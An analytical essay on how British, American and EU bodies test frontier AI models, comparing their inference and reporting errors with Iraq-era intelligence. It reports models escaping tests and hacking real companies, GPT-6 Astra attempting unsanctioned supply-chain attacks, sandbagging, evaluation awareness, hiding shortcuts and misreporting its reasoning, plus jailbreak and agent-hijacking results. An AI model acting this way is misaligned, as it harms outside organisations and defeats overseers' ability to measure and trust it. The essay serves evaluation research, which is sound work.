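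Neither body can stop a developer from releasing a model. Their governments may have other powers, but the testers do not control those powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISSI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. The British institute has better connections. Its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the government's National Cyber Security Centre.

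Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider a law requiring testing before release if it needed one, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he announced plans to strengthen a cyber security bill. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, a policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

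### Access by permission

All five leading American developers have agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older ones, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

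Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps testers tell whether a model cannot do something dangerous or merely refuses to. A refusal offers little protection if a criminal can find a way round it or steal a copy of the model without the safeguards.

The British institute also tests models before release, but it can lose access to them. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a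 month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute said in a published letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute thus depends on the consent of the developers and, in practice, of a foreign government.

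### Who decides what the public sees

The British institute posts reports on its website. It belongs to a ministry and has no regulatory powers of its own, so ministers presumably make the final decision on what it may publish. Developers also publish some of its findings in their safety documents, where they decide how to describe the problems. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that the institute found.

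CAISSI used to publish assessments of models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models and advise other agencies in private. In November the Associated Press described the halt as still in force, though NIST lists guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation that was issued under the centre's new name.

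Decisions about the centre are also moving closer to the President. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Cairncross and to the head of the White House science office. Former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

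Outsiders cannot see the rules for testing either. In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It has since refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

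### The European alternative

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents, to give Commission staff or outside experts access to a model for evaluation, and to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

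Developers are still responsible for most of the testing. The EU AI Act requires them to evaluate models that may pose what it calls systemic risk, and the EU's AI Office checks whether they have done so. Parts of the Act that require testing and transparency had taken effect by August 2026, according to ITPro. The European Commission must protect the trade secrets it obtains, so the public may get only a partial account of even a compulsory evaluation.

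A legal right of access would have helped the British institute in September. But that right is of limited use to an office without staff who can design and run a hard test. The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much work that takes.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The AI Security Institute published its own results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute did not explain in the report when or on what terms it had received the model.

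The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. These challenges test particular skills in isolation, but a real attack on an organisation requires many in sequence.

For that reason the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish them. To measure progress, researchers group the steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from an earlier study of the network.

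A test reveals a model's full ability only if the testers draw it out with suitable prompts, tools and training, a process called elicitation. In the earlier study, researchers ran each model inside a standard agent program, which lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting. They gave it security tools and condensed the record of its earlier work so that it could continue for a long time. The institute described its set-up for Mythos Preview more briefly. It had explicitly directed the model to attack, given it network access and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

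Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Its average was 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures for Mythos Preview allow a rough estimate of what happened in its seven failures. Ten attempts at an average of 22 make 220 steps, of which the three complete runs account for 96, so each failure averaged

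(220 − 96) / 7 = 17.7 steps.

Even when it failed, the model typically got more than halfway.

Three successes in ten prove that the model can complete the attack, but they measure its success rate only loosely. If the attempts are independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Small samples also make it easy to miss an ability altogether. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would fail five times in a row with probability

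0.7⁵ = 0.168,

or about 17 per cent. The institute gave several older models only five attempts at the full budget, so their lack of a complete run is weaker evidence than it looks. Their lower average progress is better evidence that they were less capable.

The institute stated these limits on its result:

- The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real organisations often have.
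- The model paid no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alarm.
- Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have produced better results.
- The model did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

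The first two limits mean the test may overstate the danger to a well-defended company, and the third means it may understate what the model can do. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A minister who read only "AI completes 32-step attack" would miss that distinction, but the institute included it in the same short report as the headline result.

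In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Nine successes split at random between two sets of ten attempts would leave one set with three or fewer about 37 per cent of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that test before.

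### How testing compares with intelligence

The institute could run the same attack ten times and count the successes. In 2002, American analysts had no such count to support their "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They could not rerun recent Iraqi history to see how often the same signs appeared without a weapons programme.

Testers can also change one condition at a time. The institute plotted the model's progress against the number of tokens it had used and found that its result was probably an underestimate. The agencies also believed they were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts, but they inferred this from Iraq's past deceptions and had no measurement to support it.

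Other people can, in principle, check a test. The British and American bodies have run a joint evaluation of an unreleased model, according to NIST, and the British institute gives away much of its testing software. When sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the abilities of its Mythos model, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compiled the public evidence. But anyone repeating the British institute's test needs both the simulated network and the model, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. Assessments that CAISSI keeps to itself are even more like intelligence estimates, because nobody outside government can check them.

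State testing bodies also resemble the UN inspectors in Iraq in depending on the party they examine for access. Iraq let the inspectors in but could make their work impossible, and a developer can withhold a model or details of how it works. Most developers want their models tested, so they are not adversaries as Saddam was, but they too have an interest in the result. Unlike the aluminium tubes at issue in Iraq, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

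Weapons intelligence and AI testing are most alike in their final step, judging how much danger an observation implies. Butler's committee distinguished among a country's capability, its possession of a weapon and its leader's wish to have one. Likewise, a successful run on The Last Ones demonstrates a capability under certain conditions, but to estimate the danger, a government also needs to know how well real networks are defended, who can obtain the model and what those people want. How well networks are defended is partly a technical question, and the institute plans to add active defenders to its simulations. An AI laboratory has no better evidence about people's intentions than an intelligence agency has.

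Real incidents can supply some of the missing evidence. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had breached the systems of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. These cases show that some models can get into real systems, but not how well they would do against the best-defended systems. They also involved behaviour that a task-completion score would not reveal. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had reached the right final result, such as a correctly booked flight. To find out whether it made a serious mistake along the way, they have to examine every step. He added that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

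## Could AI testing repeat the errors of sourcing, inference and reporting?

Some of these errors already have counterparts in AI testing. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies during tests involving the same contractor, and news reports of official test results left out important conditions. Others are still only possible. Nobody has shown that a state AI testing body relied on a fabricator like Curveball, and British officials have so far been fairly careful about inferring real danger from test scores.

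### One contractor, four developers

Irregular is a private company that tests AI models for hacking ability. In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, after a mistake by Irregular gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

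In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company. In one run Gemini cracked a password to get into that company's service. In two others it found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them.

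The developers confirmed both reports, so they are reliable. An Irregular spokesperson said the Google problem was the same one that had affected other developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By then, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported.

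Some details come only from the developers. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had broken into a real service, but Google did not name the companies or the exact model, so outsiders cannot check this. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. Google did not think the incidents warranted public disclosure, and the public learned of them from the Wall Street Journal in September. A government that waits for developers to volunteer such information could also learn of it late.

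The same kind of set-up mistake gave the models internet access in all four cases, so these are not independent findings that models can escape from secure test environments. OpenAI's agents did escape in July, when they used an unknown software flaw to get out of the company's own test and then broke into Hugging Face. Readers can easily confuse the two stories because OpenAI's name appears in both.

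The cases are better evidence of what models do once they can reach real systems, because the models came from four different developers. An incident at the AI Security Institute, which did not involve Irregular's mistake, supports the same conclusion, whereas Curveball's story never had independent support. In July the institute tested seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs, deliberately leaving internet access on so that the models could work as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

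Incident counts can still mislead. The institute listed 19 actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, but its researchers traced them to "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The OECD's AI incident monitor has two AI-generated entries for the Meta breach. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies it as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries would count the breach twice, and might not notice because the descriptions differ.

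Reliance on a shared contractor is documented only in developers' own testing, but a state body could have the same problem. The AI Security Institute has worked with Irregular on a study of how much computing power a fair test needs, and both have tested GPT-6 Astra. If both assessments used the same firm's tasks or assumptions, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. One check is to use a second contractor that builds its own test environment, but more people would then handle powerful models with their safeguards off, which creates more chances for a set-up mistake or a leak.

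### When the developer is the source

OpenAI and the AI Security Institute reached very different conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits. OpenAI reported that Astra was better at staying within them than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

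The institute's testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the target uses. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult hacking challenges in simulated environments. Astra tried to plant malicious code in software outside the challenge in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Sol.

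Both results may be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI used ordinary work tasks, while the institute chose situations likely to lead a model to misbehave and switched off the filters that would normally block an attack. A government would have needed both sets of figures to see that the new model had improved on everyday tasks but behaved worse in the institute's setting.

The state body can guard against this error by running its own tests, which takes skilled staff and the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave the institute's testers access to Astra's full chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Without it, the testers could have seen that the model attacked, but not that it had often considered whether the target was off limits.

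Corrections also have to reach everyone who used the earlier information. Souly and colleagues say that OpenAI's safety document for Astra used results from an early version of their test, which had a less realistic simulation. They later improved the test and published new figures. This involved no false claim, unlike the case of the Iraqi defector whose report the DIA never recalled. But a reader of the first document could still be using the weaker results, so a link from the old figures to the new ones would be an easy and useful precaution.

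### When a test has few hard tasks

METR, a non-government evaluator, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI ability called the 50 per cent time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. But only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

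In a group of five tasks, one more success raises the score by 20 percentage points. Running the same five again would show how consistently the model solves them, but not whether they are typical of other long tasks. METR has sometimes had few shorter tasks, too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for tasks of two to four hours came from six samples, mostly from hacking contests. A developer could raise its model's score by training it on such contests without making it better at other long tasks.

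This is a documented weakness in the test of one evaluator, METR, which has been open about it. A state body that quoted the measure without the interval would repeat the error of treating a weak source as a reliable one. So would several bodies that each cited METR and therefore appeared to confirm one another's findings.

METR could add more long tasks, but that is expensive because skilled people have to do them first to establish how long they take. Suppose METR wrote twenty new tasks of 16 hours each and timed three people on every one. That would take

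20 × 3 × 16 = 960 hours,

or 24 working weeks of 40 hours, before counting failed attempts or the work of designing the tasks. If models keep improving quickly, the new tasks might soon be too short.

### From a test score to a real danger

A test score can be misleading even before anyone uses it to judge how dangerous a model is. The AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested for cheating tried a shortcut the task did not allow, and the models did not reliably admit this when asked. If a model passes a hacking test by finding a published solution online, its score does not show that it can carry out the attack itself.

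Training data can cause a similar problem. OpenAI recorded a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but worried that the model had already seen relevant material. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra still did much better than Sol. The new test was a good check on the first result, but experts have to keep finding new flaws because each set loses its value once it enters a model's training data.

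Testers can also underestimate a danger. In 2025 the US testing body, then called CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought the product's security measures made the flaws useless to attackers. Further work showed that an attacker could combine the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

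The longest chain of inference runs from success in a test to serious harm in the world. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the test's limits, which help to separate the steps:

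| Step in the argument | What the test supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can attack the simulated network | It did so in every completed run | How much better it would do with more computing, better tools or human help |
| It could do the same to a well-defended company | The network had strong identity controls and automated protection | No security team responded, one important Windows protection was off and there were no cloud services |
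| Criminals could use it this way | The model could do it with safeguards disabled | How well the safeguards on the public version would stop them |
| They would do serious damage | The model recovered an administrator's password hash, a stored code that can give control of systems | What attackers want, and how quickly victims would notice and recover |

Another limit came from a mistake. A badly configured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. The 12 successes are good evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do from that starting point. If its true success rate there were only 75 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be

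0.75¹² = 0.032,

or about 3 per cent. But they say very little about whether it could have broken in from outside, because it started every run with that access. Repeating the test could not fix this, just as more reports from Curveball could not confirm his story.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre interpreted the result carefully. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that it did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He based that judgement on evidence from outside the test, the weak security that his agency often finds in real companies.

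Haigh also predicted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. This prediction adds a second estimate to the first, because it assumes that open models will keep trailing the leading ones by four to six months. The AI Security Institute measured that gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but at 4 to 7 months for two more recent models. Someone who later cited "Astra-level open models in 2027" as a fact, and based a further forecast on it, would be layering. Haigh did not do this, since he named the estimate he was using and kept the word "likely".

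Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another test, which involved attacks on current, commercially available software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved none of the challenges at the hardest level. This does not contradict the Zero Energy result, but it shows that a model can solve the institute's hardest network test and still be far from able to attack every target.

Independent replication is the best check on this kind of error, but much of the effort goes into building a new test. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so another dozen would cost roughly $2,000, but they would have the same router fault unless somebody had noticed it. A separate team that built its own network would probably not repeat that mistake, but the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's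 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute plans to correct the network and test models from both outside and inside, which is less work but only a partial remedy.

### When can anyone test a suspicion of hidden ability?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of such evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found examples of GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming in evaluations, known as sandbagging, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. A low score could therefore be false, but these findings do not show that any particular one is.

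A calculation shows how much the suspicion should matter. The figures are illustrative. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test never wrongly reports the ability in a model that lacks it. If the test misses a real ability one time in ten, the probability that the model has the ability after a clean result is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.82 = 0.024,

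or about 2.4 per cent. If evaluation awareness makes the test miss the ability half the time, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111,

or about 11 per cent. A suspicious tester can therefore reasonably take much less comfort from the same clean result.

If a model with the ability always hid it, a clean result would leave the probability that the model has the ability at 20 per cent. A clean result could never raise that probability, so a tester who becomes more worried because of one is repeating the "cover story" mistake about the aluminium tubes.

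Poor results can justify more suspicion when a model fails easy tasks but passes harder ones of the same kind. A model that lacked the ability would rarely produce that pattern, so concealed ability may be a better explanation than inability.

Testers can check the suspicion that a model is hiding an ability when that suspicion predicts something that a real lack of ability does not. They can give the model a little extra training on the task and see whether its score jumps, which is more likely if it already had the ability. They can also make the task look less like a test, or compare the result with what users report. The calculation also needs an estimate of how often these methods miss a hidden ability. Testers can get one from an auditing game, in which one team prepares models with a hidden behaviour and another tries to detect it. The AI Security Institute has used such a game to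 evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging. However, a model that has learned to hide an ability on its own may be harder to catch than one prepared by researchers.

Repeating the same test helps much less. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a model with the ability recognises the test and hides it every time, and otherwise each run misses the ability one time in ten. The test misses with probability

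0.25 + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.325,

so one clean result reduces the 20 per cent prior to about 7.5 per cent. A second run of the same test reduces it only to about 6 per cent. A different test that the model cannot recognise, and that also misses one time in ten, would reduce it to about 0.8 per cent.

If a low score suggests that a model is hiding its abilities and a high score shows that it is dangerous, no score can reassure testers. Thezvi worried about sandbagging when GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on some biological tests fell slightly, but admitted that the worry came more from a general concern than from these scores. The general concern is reasonable, given OpenAI's own reports of evaluation awareness. Testers can keep such a suspicion open to refutation by writing down in advance which results would reduce it.

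The stronger checks have drawbacks. Extra training may require deeper access than a developer usually gives, and could produce a more dangerous version of the model. Testing under realistic conditions can harm outsiders, as the institute's July incident showed. Reading a model's chain of thought is easier but is becoming less reliable. In OpenAI's tests on reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter its chain of thought in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

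A model's awareness that it is being tested can also cause a false alarm. Astra sometimes justified its simulated attacks by saying that the targets were not real. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks, but they note that the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also gave false reasons for doubt, claiming that a 64-character code was one character short and therefore fake. After the July incident, the institute's staff replayed the events with simulated tools and built 100 further scenarios (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026), which let them study whether one alarming event was part of a wider pattern without putting anyone outside at risk.

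### How the Astra findings reached the public

The 29 per cent figure for Astra came from unusual conditions. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios that were likely to bring out the behaviour. In most, Astra began with a summary of earlier attempts at the challenge, all of which had failed, and the internet appeared to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated every reply from the computer systems and people Astra contacted. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters to see how the model would behave without them.

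The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in normal use. It may be too low even for the test, because some runs ended before the model could finish its attack.

The testers also checked how much Astra's behaviour depended on their instructions. The standard wording listed the networks that Astra was allowed to attack, which did not include the internet. In ten scenarios chosen because Astra had often misbehaved in them, it tried to plant malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49.

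The institute specified in the title of its post, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, that the attacks were simulated. The next day, Help Net Security left out this key condition in its headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). That wording also best fits the runs with the plainest instructions, in which the model attacked in only 8 per cent of cases. A reader who saw the 29.2 per cent figure below the headline could easily assume that it came from those runs.

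The article itself was much better, explaining that the tests were simulated, the filters were off and Astra might have noticed the simulation. Both Help Net Security and Financial Express wrote that Astra "completed" an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, though the institute's category included attempts that a simulated software maintainer blocked. The testers also wrote of "complete" attacks, so the press was not solely responsible.

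Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* made a more serious change by treating evidence of what a model is inclined to do as evidence of what it can do. The Italian site mentioned the simulation and the missing safeguards, but wrote that the institute had confirmed the model's hacking abilities. The test was mainly about whether Astra would attack outside its limits. It could not show that the attacks would work against real people, because an AI model played their part.

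Engadget's report on the December results left out a different caveat. It said that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try", but didn't mention the router mistake that had given the model access to internal services. The test had therefore not established that the model could get in from outside. Mathur did explain the mistake, quoting the institute, but also called Zero Energy a small and weakly defended network. That description applies to The Last Ones, the older network on which the institute had tested Mythos Preview.

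Coverage can also be too reassuring. In December 2025 the British government announced the AI Security Institute's first report on trends in AI. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* put only the improvement in its headline, though the article included the weakness.

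The documented cases of lost caveats in AI testing are mostly in headlines and press summaries. Unlike in the case of the Iraq dossier, the institute published the full results with their limits, so anyone could compare them with the coverage. If an official summary of one of the American testing body's unpublished assessments left out a condition, only people with access to the original would know.

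Testing bodies can make caveats harder to lose by putting the most important ones in the same sentence as the result, such as "In simulations with its safeguards off, Astra tried to plant malicious code in 29 per cent of runs." Newspapers would prefer a shorter sentence, and an editor can still cut the caveats, but readers can recover them if the testing body publishes the full report. Detailed reports can also help attackers, and future models may learn the test from them, so a testing body may have to keep some tasks secret and let a trusted outside team check them.

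## Could groupthink or political pressure distort AI testing?

There is no publicly known case of officials or a developer making the British or American testing body change a finding. But in the spring of 2026 the White House removed the American centre's new director, told the centre to take down an announcement and then stopped it from publishing its assessments.

The leaders who took their countries to war in Iraq had reason to welcome alarming assessments. Governments now want protection from dangerous AI but also the economic growth they expect AI to bring, so testers can face pressure either to overstate the risks or to understate them.

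### Reasons to alarm and reasons to reassure

A testing body exists because a government thinks AI may be dangerous. If its testers found nothing worrying for several years, ministers would have less reason to fund it. The testers would also take the blame if a model they had judged harmless helped someone carry out a serious attack. They might then overstate the danger of later models, as the intelligence agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons after underestimating them before 1991. Rivalry with China adds a reason to find fault with Chinese models.

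Other incentives encourage testers to report reassuring results. A government counting on AI for growth will not welcome a finding that delays a product. Developers can refuse to hand over their next model, and some testers may hope to work for those developers later.

Such incentives can change a verdict even when testers read the evidence correctly. Imagine a tester who must call a model either dangerous or safe, and who thinks the probability that it is dangerous is p. Let M be the cost to him of missing a real danger and F the cost to him of a false alarm. He does better to raise the alarm when

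p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

If missing a danger would be four times as bad for a tester as raising a false alarm, he will raise the alarm whenever he puts the probability of danger above 20 per cent. If a false alarm would be four times as bad for him, perhaps because his office would lose access to the next model, he will keep quiet until the probability passes 80 per cent. Two honest testers, one in each position, would give opposite verdicts if they both put the probability at 50 per cent. They could avoid this by reporting the probability and leaving ministers to weigh the consequences.

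The evidence from 2026 supports some of these incentives better than others. Alarming results do not seem to have brought the American centre much money, since its budget was still small in November. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, some people argue that moving closer to President Trump might bring the centre more money. If so, it would gain more from good relations with the White House than from alarming results. The British institute has a bigger budget to protect, but its reports on Mythos Preview and Zero Energy listed the conditions that made its results less alarming.

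No developer is known to have withdrawn a model because it disliked a result. The British institute published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December it had tested OpenAI's next version. Anthropic declined to submit models to the institute in September, but reportedly because the Trump administration had asked it to. That was still political pressure on the British testers, since a foreign government's wishes affected what they could examine.

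Developers can also influence tests by helping with them. A former federal official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from AI companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Testers who rely on such guidance may miss the same problems the developer missed.

Growth policy has weakened testing most clearly by reducing the time for it. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI testing hours before he was due to sign it, saying he was concerned it could hurt American companies competing with China. CyberScoop's sources said the draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release. In the order he signed on 2 June, he asked some companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *Trump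 signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. A month is enough to run existing tests, but the British institute needed five months to build Zero Energy. A shorter period therefore makes testers more likely to miss something new, even if nobody tells them what to conclude.

### New names and new tasks

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. At the same time, Kyle's department, which runs the institute, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. The department therefore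 had a reason to want good relations with a company whose models it was testing.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI would still test models for dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, but it would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, help guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

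Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn from reducing long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the centre had kept testing, so MacKenzie was right about its main work. Carvao's point applies better to the added tasks, because a body that must also defend American companies against foreign rules has an interest in how well their models score.

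Lutnick also told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks". This is sensible if it means risks that a test can reveal, but if it means risks that someone has already demonstrated, testers could take a lack of evidence as reassurance, as the agencies did about Iraq's bomb programme in 1990.

The centre's second name change, in autumn 2026, is weaker evidence about its independence than the first. On 29 September Trump had ordered agencies across the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

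### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. The evaluation followed from Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* contains both a summary of the findings and a statement by Lutnick, so readers can compare them:

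| | CAISI's summary | Lutnick's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model beats DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks | "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" |
| Risk | Weak security and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security | Relying on foreign AI "is dangerous and shortsighted" |
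| Models covered | Three models from one Chinese company | "Foreign AI" and "adversary AI" |

Lutnick dropped the word "may" and extended a finding about one company to every foreign developer. The testers had not examined a French or Canadian model, or one from another Chinese company. He was somewhat more precise in his own post about the report, writing that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*).

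The security findings are the strongest part of the evaluation. When testers used a common trick for getting round safety rules, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The agents were tested in a simulation, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

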